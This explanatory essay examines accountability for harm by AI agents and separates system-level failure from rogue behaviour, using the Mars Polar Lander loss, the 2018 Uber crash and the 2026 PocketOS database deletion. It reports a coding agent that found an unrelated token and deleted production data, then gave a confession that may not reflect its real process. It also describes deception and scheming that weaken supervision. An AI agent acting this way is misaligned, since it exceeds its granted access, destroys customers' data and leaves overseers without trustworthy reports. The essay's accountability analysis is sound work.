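# Accountability for Harm by Autonomous AI Agents: System Failure and Rogue Behaviour

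## How an agent can do harm when every part works

An AI agent is a language model that is given a goal and a set of tools, then chooses and carries out a series of actions with little human direction. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent can search a file system, write and run a program, send an email or change a server's settings, then use the result to choose its next action. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) lists uses such as booking trips, drafting insurance claims from hospital bills and personal emails, and doing the first reading of medical scans, all tasks in which a mistake can harm someone.

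When an agent does harm, there are usually two competing explanations. The first is that its permissions, tools, instructions and supervision each worked as intended but together produced the harm. The second is that the agent acted against its instructions, or against limits it had shown it recognised. Which explanation is right affects who is responsible and what needs to be fixed. If the permissions were too wide, the organisation that granted them bears some responsibility and can narrow them immediately. If the model disregards prohibitions, the fault probably lies in its training, and everyone else who uses that model has the same problem.

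### What an agent consists of

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and returns text. It can write a command to delete a file, but a second program, often called a scaffold or harness, has to run it. That program sends the model the goal, the instructions and a description of the available tools. The model's reply either addresses the user or requests a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the record of the task and sends the record back to the model. This loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished or the task reaches a limit on time or money. A long task can take hundreds of rounds.

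The tools are ordinary software, such as a command line, a browser or a database connection. Other computers accept commands from these tools because the tools present credentials, meaning passwords, keys or access tokens. A credential grants all the powers of the account behind it, including those the task doesn't need. The model's instructions come in layers from several people, and they arrive through the same channel as everything else it reads, including web pages and emails written by strangers. Human supervisors may approve each action, monitor a summary, or check the agent's work the next morning.

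Here, the developer is whoever trains the model, the deployer is whoever puts the agent into use and grants its access, and the user is whoever gives it a task.

| Part | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the text that selects each action | Developer |
| Loop software | Passes text to the model, runs the tools, keeps the record | Whoever built the agent: the developer, the deployer or a separate company |
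| Tools | Carry out the actions | Their makers; the deployer decides which ones to connect |
| Credentials | Make other systems accept the actions | Deployer, sometimes the user |
| Instructions | State the goal and the limits | Developer (general rules), deployer (standing instructions), user (the task) |
| Supervisors | Approve, watch or interrupt | Deployer or user |

One person tinkering at home can be both deployer and user, and a large AI company can be all three. More often, the parts belong to different firms. Gabison and Xian distinguish companies that provide models from those that provide agents, and observe that the agent companies mostly get their models from outside. In larger systems, one agent, the orchestrator, assigns subtasks to others, so some instructions come from a machine.

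### Two explanations of one deletion

Suppose a firm's storage is filling up, and an employee asks an agent to remove whatever nobody has opened for a year. The deletion tool removes any folder named in a command, and the agent has an administrator's credential, which also works on the backup server. Nobody has needed the backups in the past year, so nobody has opened them, and the agent removes them. The employee sees a summary reading "unused files removed", which is true. This is a system-level failure, meaning harm that comes from how the parts of a system combine, even when each part did what its makers designed it to do. Better instructions would have helped, but Gabison and Xian note that anticipating every scenario in a task specification would be impossibly costly, so some gaps always remain.

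Suppose the standing instructions also told the agent to leave the backup server alone, and its output repeated that instruction, noted that it had not yet freed enough space, and requested the deletion anyway. That would be rogue behaviour, meaning harmful action by an agent against its instructions or against limits it had recognised. "Recognised" here means that the limit appears in text the model produced, or that its actions make sense only if it had used the information. It implies nothing about an inner life. An engineer looking for the cause would suspect misalignment, a mismatch between what a model's training leads it to pursue and what its developer or user intended. Gabison and Xian also describe deception, in which a system induces false beliefs in the person it works for, and scheming, in which it pursues other aims while appearing to cooperate. Both weaken supervision, because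 a supervisor learns what an agent did mostly from the agent's own reports.

The case is harder to classify if the loop software removes the line about backups from the model's input. The line is in the instructions at the start, but as the record of the task grows, the software shortens it to fit the amount of text the model can take in at once. Forty rounds after the line is removed, the agent deletes the backups. The firm can truthfully say that it had forbidden this, but the prohibition was no longer in the model's input when the model produced the command. This is a system-level failure, although an investigator who found the instruction at the top of the log and looked no further would probably classify it as rogue behaviour.

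Both explanations can also hold at once, because an agent that disregards a prohibition still needs a credential that works on the backup server. Evidence of rogue behaviour by the model therefore does not rule out careless permissions set by the deployer, or vice versa.

### Accidents without a broken part

The idea that a system can cause harm when no single part is to blame is older than language models. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it in *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, because the light tracked the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position. The plant seemed to have too much water in it, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was small and rather ordinary, but together they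 ruined the reactor.

Perrow traced such accidents to two properties. A system has interactive complexity when its parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and its operators cannot readily see. It has tight coupling when one step follows another quickly, with little slack and little chance to pause or substitute. Complexity produces unexpected combinations, and tight coupling lets their effects spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called serious accidents "normal" in systems with both properties, meaning that they follow from the system's structure, not that they are frequent. He also thought that extra safety devices could make things worse by adding further interactions.

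Agents fit this description well. A general-purpose agent with a command line and a broad credential can link systems that their designers never thought of as linked, and it can issue the next command seconds after the last. The fit is closer for complexity than for coupling, because a deployer can usually make an agent wait an hour before deleting anything, whereas reactor operators cannot choose how fast heat builds up in the core.

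Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on software and accidents for decades, agrees with much of Perrow's diagnosis but is less pessimistic. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, she defines system accidents as those that arise from interactions among components rather than from the failure of a single one. She sees safety as a property of the whole system. MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson* traces the approach to the aerospace engineers who built American intercontinental missiles in the 1950s. The approach distinguishes reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it keeps doing what its specification requires, but whether that is safe depends on what the other parts do with the result, which nobody can find out by testing the part alone.

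Leveson's remedy works back from the harm. Under her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), designers first identify the constraints that the system must never break. Understanding Society's *System safety engineering* (2014) gives her example from the chemical plant at Bhopal, where the toxic compound methyl isocyanate must never come into contact with water. The designers then ask what enforces each constraint. For the storage agent, the constraint might be "never delete the only copy of anything". The problem is that no single part in the table above has the job of enforcing it.

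Adding a backup does not necessarily help either. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson describes how the first Ariane 5 rocket carried a main and a backup guidance computer. Both shut themselves down on the same unexpected value, as their designers intended. A backup protects against random wear but offers little protection against a design error that both copies share. A deployer who uses one copy of a model to check another should expect a similar problem.

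### The Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's clearest case is the Mars Polar Lander. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission and Lockheed Martin Astronautics was the prime contractor. On 3 December 1999 the craft turned its antenna away from Earth, as planned, to enter the Martian atmosphere, and nobody heard from it again.

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that signalled when the leg touched the ground. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and accepted a touchdown once any one of them had given two positive readings in a row, so that it would ignore a single stray reading. The engines then had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, because a lander that keeps thrusting can tip over. Each of these design choices was sound on its own.

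But the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, a kilometre or more above the surface. *Error Checking*, a Dr. Dobb's programming column that reconstructs the code from the investigators' flowcharts, quotes durations of 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds from one test on a later lander and 16, 12 and 25 from another. Any signal longer than 10 milliseconds can cover two readings, and five of these six were longer than that. Once the software accepted a touchdown, it stored the result, and the code never cleared it.

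For most of the descent the stored result had no effect, because another rule kept the software from using touchdown data until the craft was 40 metres up. The engineers had written that rule partly to guard against false signals, but it only delayed the effect of this one. At 40 metres the software began to use the data, which already included a recorded touchdown, and stopped the engines. According to Casani (2000), in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the lander was falling at about 13 metres per second when the thrust ended and hit the ground at about 22, where the design called for 2.4.

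Leveson writes that in most of the spacecraft losses she studied, the components met their specifications and their combined behaviour caused the disaster. Casani, who had chaired JPL's investigation of the Mars Polar Lander loss, told Congress that the software meant to ignore early touchdown signals was "not properly implemented". The two statements are compatible. According to Dr. Dobb's, ignoring those signals was a system-level requirement that never reached the specification the programmers worked from, so the software met its own specification but not the system's. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) likewise records that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for verifying immunity to the signals.

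It is fair to call this a plain bug, since the crash happened because nobody reset a single variable. But competent programmers wrote the bug and competent testers passed it because a requirement got lost between two documents, just as the line about backups dropped out of the agent's record.

People had chances to catch the error. NASA notes that after engineers corrected the wiring in a test of the legs, they did not repeat the full test. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) adds that nobody tested the touchdown software with the lander in its flight configuration. According to the report, a team of more than 50 senior experts had listed a premature touchdown signal as a way to lose the craft before the landing, but the contractor's description of the software had satisfied them. The project had about half the money of the previous Mars landing. Much of the contractor's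 development staff worked 60 hours a week, and many key technical areas had only one person each.

This is only the probable cause. The investigators had little doubt about it, but they still listed six other failures as plausible. No flight data confirm it, because the project had left out the radio link that would have reported on the descent to save money. AI agents tend to leave logs, so investigators of an agent's failure are more likely to have a record to check.

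### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

Who was responsible for the lander? The question runs together several others, and so does the same question about an agent.

Something causes harm if it made a difference to that harm. The sensors helped cause the crash, but nobody blames them. A person is blameworthy only if they could have known better and acted differently. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished, and it can fall on people who deserve no blame. Gabison and Xian explain that under the strict liability US courts usually apply to products, a manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that it took care. Accountability is an actor's duty to explain its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. JPL's investigation and the hearing in Congress were accountability of a sort, regardless of who was to blame.

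An agent can cause harm, but philosophers dispute whether it could ever deserve blame. In practice it has nothing to pay with and no stake in a penalty, so liability and accountability have to fall on people or organisations. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an exception, an agent that earns enough to cover its server costs and keeps running after its owner dies. They suggest that a court might seize the agent's funds, much as maritime law allows a court to arrest a ship whose owner is out of reach.

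Accountability is usually hard to assign because many people are involved, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Each contributor's share in a large system looks too small, or too remote from the result, to justify blame. Another spacecraft loss in Leveson's paper closely fits Nissenbaum's description. In April 1999 a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered one wrong constant. Several people handled parts of the process for such constants, but each fully understood only their own part, and the investigators could not find anyone in charge of the whole process. On launch day the software reported no rotation, though it should have registered the Earth's rotation, and nobody was assigned to monitor that figure. Nissenbaum thought institutions had allowed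 accountability to erode and could restore it, partly through clearer standards of care and stricter liability. She also warned against the convenient habit of blaming the computer.

Andreas Matthias made a stronger claim in 2004: when a learning machine does harm, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed. He called this the responsibility gap. He argued that people can fairly be blamed only if they had some control over what happened and some ability to foresee it. A learning machine acts on rules that its maker did not write and cannot fully predict, so neither the maker nor the operator meets these conditions, and the machine itself is not a fit object of blame. Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the gap into four, concerning blame, moral accountability, public accountability and the active duty to prevent harm.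 *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) traces this debate and claims a formal proof that accountability resting on single parties fails beyond a certain degree of autonomy.

Some critics deny that there is a responsibility gap, and others deny that it matters. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that the gap does not exist. Tibebu and Shemtaga credit him with a forward-looking alternative, in which holding someone responsible is mainly a way of getting things put right. Peter Königs doubts that such gaps would be a real problem, since existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. A simpler reply may be the most convincing for AI agents. Deployers usually know when they cannot predict what an agent will do, so they can be blamed, as for any other decision, if they give it an administrator's credential anyway.

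That reply works well for the storage agent but less well elsewhere. It establishes blame for running a risk, and that blame can be slight even when the harm is enormous. The reply is also weaker when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm. Matthias also had in mind machines that learn as they operate. A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed while it is in use, so developers and deployers can test it beforehand, though never on every input it will meet. The remaining gap seems narrow, and it concerns blame. Legislators can still assign liability without finding fault, and a company can still owe the public an explanation of something it could not have foreseen.

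The opposite error is to blame someone who had little to do with the outcome. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, a person with little control absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure and protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the operators at Three Mile Island, and the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 is another well-known candidate. With AI agents, the most likely candidate is an employee whose job is to click "approve" and who, after approving two hundred harmless requests that day, approves a harmful one.

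### Four questions for every case

Companies, journalists and courts tend to decide early who or what is to blame. An investigator can ask four questions about any incident to keep the evidence separate from the judgement of blame.

1. **What did its makers design each part to do, and did it do it?** The lander shows why one has to ask which document contains the design. A part can satisfy its own specification while a requirement on the whole system goes unmet.

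2. **What instructions did the agent have, and what did it show it knew?** Answering this takes the text that the model received at the moment it acted, as well as the text that somebody wrote at the start. Explanations that a model produces afterwards are weak evidence, because it can generate a fluent account of its conduct whether or not the account is right.

3. **Who could have stopped it, and what did they see?** A supervisor with a stop button and a misleading summary had less control than the organisation chart implies. Someone who never looked at the screen may have had more, by way of the permissions they granted months earlier.

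4. **Who answered for the harm?** The answer may be a court judgment or a payment, or it may be a published investigation, a dismissal, or an apology from a company that blames its software. Sometimes it is nobody, and then one has to find out whether that is because no one deserved blame or because no one had the power to ask.

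## A self-driving test car kills a pedestrian, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and computers. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to sit at the wheel and take over in an emergency, was unhurt.

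As with many AI agents, the car's software chose and carried out the actions while one person watched, though it contained no language model. The record is unusually complete. The criminal case ended in 2023, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, spent 20 months investigating the crash. The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign fault, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's logs and cameras, phone records and interviews.

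### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop that Uber had mapped and its test fleet had driven about 50,000 times. It carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class, such as driving along a lane.

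| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class assigned to Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and travelling along the left lane, alternating |
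| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez turns the wheel, which disengages the software |

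The gradual loss of speed had nothing to do with Herzberg. The car was slowing for a right turn ahead.

The software lost track of the woman's path because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's class. As she walked steadily across the road, it therefore registered her as a series of new objects, most of them stationary. The NTSB gives no reason for this rule. Presumably it arose because the software used an object's class to predict its path, so a new class called for a new prediction. The rule was avoidable, since Uber later changed the software to keep the earlier positions.

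The software also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted such a crossing from her measured speed, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did. Uber knew that people cross in the middle of a block, and in effect it relied on its operators to handle this hazard. It trained them to watch for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they encountered them on test drives.

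When the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, about 70 per cent of the acceleration of gravity, or a very abrupt change in deceleration. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber wanted to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres, which is a sensible concern for a car in traffic. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB does not link these to hard braking.

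After the delay, the software would brake up to its limit only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. The limits may have mattered more than the delay. Uber also restricted how quickly deceleration could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed, so even without the delay, braking would have cut the car's speed by only about 8 mph in 1.2 seconds. The brakes were capable of about 0.92 g on that road, which would have cut it by roughly 24 mph in the same time.

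The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. With its braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with the same model at the same speed, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for ranking the commands, so that both systems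 could run together.

Finally, the operator got almost no warning. Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated* quotes the preliminary finding that the system was "not designed to alert the operator". According to the final report, an alert did sound, but only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber expected the operator to watch the road and recognise an emergency unprompted. The one-second delay was partly meant to let her take control, but the system did not alert her when it began.

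### What the software and the operator knew

The logs recorded no sensor or system fault during the trip. The classifier performed badly, but the NTSB treats that as an expected limitation of software under development, which the rest of the system should have covered. The other parts worked as Uber and Volvo had designed them to. Each exclusion had a stated or plausible reason, and each left a gap that Vasquez ultimately had to fill.

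This makes the crash a system-level failure, with no sign of rogue behaviour by the software. Its instructions were to drive the mapped loop and avoid obstacles. It detected something on the road for more than five seconds, but the logs contain no evidence that it identified a person and continued anyway.

Vasquez, on the other hand, acted against a limit she knew. Uber banned phone use at the wheel and covered the ban in training. A camera inside the car recorded her taking a phone from a backpack before the drive and placing it at the bottom of the centre console. Her account with a video service streamed a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., and the crash happened at 9:58. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the console, including once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch where the crash later occurred. She looked down 23 times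 in the last three minutes. Her final glance down began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds.

She told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using Uber's tablet, on which operators recorded unusual events. The tablet's data show no such activity. The evidence that she was watching the show is strong but indirect, because the camera could not see the phone during the drive.

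An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. Investigators who visited at the same hour found the road much better lit than it looks in the car's very dark footage, and a police officer driving the car could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet. The NTSB says even a careful driver might not have seen her when the car first detected her, because the car was still coming out of a bend, but it calculates that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and react.

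### Who else could have stopped it

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which it described as an operational decision that let it run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two operators (Fortune, 2019). According to the NTSB, the change removed a second chance to spot a hazard and gave the remaining operator a reason to look away from the road. Vasquez could also hardly have streamed television for 40 minutes with a colleague in the next seat to see it.

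Uber could have seen what Vasquez was doing through its own camera inside the car. Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported an infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they still identified 18 operators who had broken the phone ban. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings, and she had received a performance award at the end of 2017. True Story Award's *I'm the Operator* describes a poster in the company's garage that warned against looking at a phone while driving.

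These failures reflected a wider lack of safety management at the Advanced Technologies Group. It employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. Its head of operations managed safety as an extra duty and had no experience in the field. The group had a drug-testing policy but never tested Vasquez, even after the crash. Investigators found no sign that she was impaired.

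Arizona required very little of companies testing self-driving cars. A company testing cars with nobody inside had to send the state a written statement that the cars met a few basic conditions. Uber had to submit nothing, because Vasquez was in the car as its operator. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but 20 months later the state had not changed its rules, and any other company could still test as Uber had. The federal road safety agency invited developers to submit safety assessments but did not require or evaluate them. Sixteen developers had submitted one by late 2019, when California alone had issued 62 testing permits.

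The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively and lacking measures to counter their growing inattention. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

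The design of the central reservation is relevant to Herzberg's share of the responsibility. Four signs there directed pedestrians to use the crosswalk, but the reservation also had a decorative brick surface that looked like a path. The city replaced the brick with rocks after the crash.

### Who answered for the death

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a short letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney concluded, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). That removed the conflict, so she returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. The NTSB released its findings on Uber's safety culture eight months later.

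Fortune (2019) reported in March that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme. Uber kept its test cars off public roads for nine months. When it resumed testing, it limited them to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car. It created a separate safety department, and its new software braked even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. In Uber's simulation of the crash, that software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg.

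Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, more than five years after the crash, and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to Scripps News' *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*, the conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. IoT World Today's *Uber Driver Pleads Guilty in Self-Driving Crash* recounts that her lawyers had argued Uber should share the legal responsibility because it had not required a second employee and the automatic emergency braking was off. Gizmodo's *Human Pleads Guilty in First Ever Self-Driving Pedestrian Death* took the plea to mean that "the human" was to blame in this case, answering a long debate.

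### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

Vasquez's phone use is the main reason to doubt that she was a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, someone blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent. She had a working brake, a clear view and enough time, and nobody had misled her about her job. The term would fit much better if she had missed Herzberg because she was looking down to record an event on the tablet, as Uber required.

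The case in favour rests on how poorly people supervise machines that seldom fail. Operators who have come to trust a system stop monitoring it adequately, which researchers call automation complacency. The studies that the NTSB cites found it in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and the agency itself had found it in the 1995 grounding of the passenger ship Royal Majesty. The effect is weaker in simple tasks. *The Psychology of Vigilance* (Davies and Parasuraman, 1982) reported that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so better software can produce worse supervision. Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, cited those uneventful trips to explain her conduct and called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

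Visual Expert argues that the agency contradicted itself by documenting how badly people supervise self-driving cars and then concluding that Vasquez caused the crash. This is overstated, because the agency also listed Uber's failure to address complacency among the contributing causes. But the criticism has some merit, because the estimate of two to four seconds assumes an attentive supervisor, and the research suggests that few people would stay attentive for long.

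Still, complacency is only a partial excuse. It readily explains why her gaze wandered, but less obviously why she started a television show before the car had reached a public road. The NTSB called one of her long glances "deliberate" and described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency. These descriptions seem to conflict, but both may be true if months of uneventful driving had persuaded her that the show was harmless.

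The distinction matters less when judging Uber, which only had to foresee that some operators would stop watching. It had already caught 18 operators using phones. In 2017, after a crash in Florida, the NTSB had also urged six makers of partly automated cars to develop better ways of detecting inattentive drivers. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber later acknowledged that it had underestimated how hard the operators' task would be. It responded with a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when an operator looked away for several seconds.

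Vasquez therefore fits Elish's description only in part. She had real control and gave it up, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had chosen to rely mainly on one person's attention to protect against gaps in its software, and it rarely checked whether that person was attentive. Uber reached a settlement and its programme was suspended, but the only criminal conviction was that of Vasquez, its employee.

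## Coding agents that deleted live databases and systems, 2025 and 2026

Uber employed someone to watch its car, but companies that use coding agents often have nobody watching each step, because saving that person's time is much of the reason for using an agent. A coding agent writes and changes programs, and it usually has a command line that can also reach the servers where those programs run. Those servers host a production environment, which serves customers, and often a separate staging environment for testing changes. The separation protects customers only if nothing working in staging can reach production.

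### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, the date on the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page, the coding agent Cursor was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. Cursor, made by the company of the same name, was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

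The founder, Jer Crane, reported the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had met a credential mismatch, meaning a login detail did not match what a server expected. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage on the servers of Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. The deletion required a credential, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. This was an API (application programming interface) token, which lets one program send commands to another. The agent used it to send a single command, and Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds.

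In a statement on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the API carried out the command.

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service, but it gave access to everything in the PocketOS account. Crane says that Railway never warned him of this and that all its tokens had the same power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, for a single workspace, project or environment within a project, but concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Railway's tokens differed in how much of an account they covered, but Abdelwahab describes none that was limited to one kind of operation, except for a type intended for outside apps.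 Crane therefore probably could not have made a token that could change domains but not delete storage. Custom domains normally belong to the live service, so even a narrower token might have covered the live database.

Railway's API required no confirmation because it had always run any command that came with a valid token. Companies' automatic software-update scripts rely on an immediate response, since nobody is there to confirm a command. The API deleted volumes immediately, while people who deleted one through Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems, had 48 hours to change their minds.

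### The backups that seemed to be gone

The deletion also destroyed the database's backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume, and he quoted a warning in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all of them. The most recent copy he could still access was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

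Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes from the time they got in touch. According to Abdelwahab, the command had also deleted Railway's records of the backups, so the backups looked unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who have not set up their own.

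Reports differ on whether any data remained missing. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* describes a remaining three-month gap in the data. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data, and Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete. The gap probably existed on Saturday, when PocketOS was running on its old copy, and was later filled. If so, the lasting harm was about two days of disruption and a lot of manual work by small businesses that had never chosen to use an agent.

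Railway then changed its API so that every deletion waits 48 hours and the customer can undo it, and it added the same delay to deleting backups. It also promised to reconsider how it presents the different tokens.

### What each part was for

Most of the parts did what somebody had designed them to do.

| Part | Its purpose | Its role in the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Complete a routine task in staging | Chose to delete a volume, found a token and sent the command |
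| Staging environment | Keep trial changes away from customers | Did not confine the agent, whose command reached production |
| Token | For Crane, manage domains; for Railway, open the whole account | Made the API accept the deletion |
| API | Run valid commands at once, as automatic scripts require | Deleted the volume without asking |
| Dashboard delay | Let people undo a deletion | Played no part, because the command went through the API |
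| Volume backups | Restore earlier versions of the data | Seemed to vanish with the volume |
| Written rules for the agent | Discourage guesses and destructive commands | Had no effect on what the token could do |

On this evidence, the deletion was a system-level failure similar to that of the Mars Polar Lander. Crane thought the token was a domain token, but Railway treated it as an account token, just as two groups of engineers on the lander had worked from different documents.

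But the agent played a more active part than the table suggests. The task did not require a deletion. The agent could have resolved the mismatched credential in staging harmlessly, for example by asking the user for the right one. Instead, it acted on an unchecked assumption about what it was deleting and used a credential that nobody had given it for the task.

Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, grants that the agent broke its written rules but argues that it never exceeded the access it had been handed. But PocketOS only left the token in a file that the agent could read, which did not give the agent permission to use it. Most contractors who needed to get into a locked room and found a key in somebody else's desk would know to ask before using it. The comparison has limits, since coding agents read files constantly and Crane mentions no label that reserved this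 token for domains. Still, another agent with the same access might have stopped and reported the mismatch.

### What the agent's confession is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and called its reply "the agent on the record, in writing." The agent quoted a rule against guessing, then said it had assumed that the deletion would affect only staging. It said it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. It also quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them, and concluded that it had violated every principle it was given.

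Many readers treated the reply as an admission by someone who knew what had happened. A person can at least try to remember why they did something, but a language model generates an explanation from the text it receives, which here would have been its instructions, the record of the task and Crane's question. Unless that record included reasoning from before the deletion, the model could only produce an account that fitted the events. The question came from the owner of the deleted database, and the rules were already in the input, so an apology that quoted them was likely whatever had led to the command.

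The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* advised caution because some of the details came from the chatbot itself. Gizmodo noticed that the punctuation and spacing in the published confession were oddly garbled for a chatbot.

Crane's account supports parts of the confession. He says the rules quoted in it are consistent with his project's rules and Cursor's documented instructions, and he confirms that nobody had asked for a deletion. There is no such support for the claim that the agent guessed. The claim is plausible, because the agent was working in staging, but the model may equally have produced the command without addressing which environment it would affect. The steps that led up to the command would be much better evidence, because they would show what the agent had read about the volume, how the file described the token, and whether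 the model's output had raised any doubt. Crane's post quotes the command and the confession, but not those steps.

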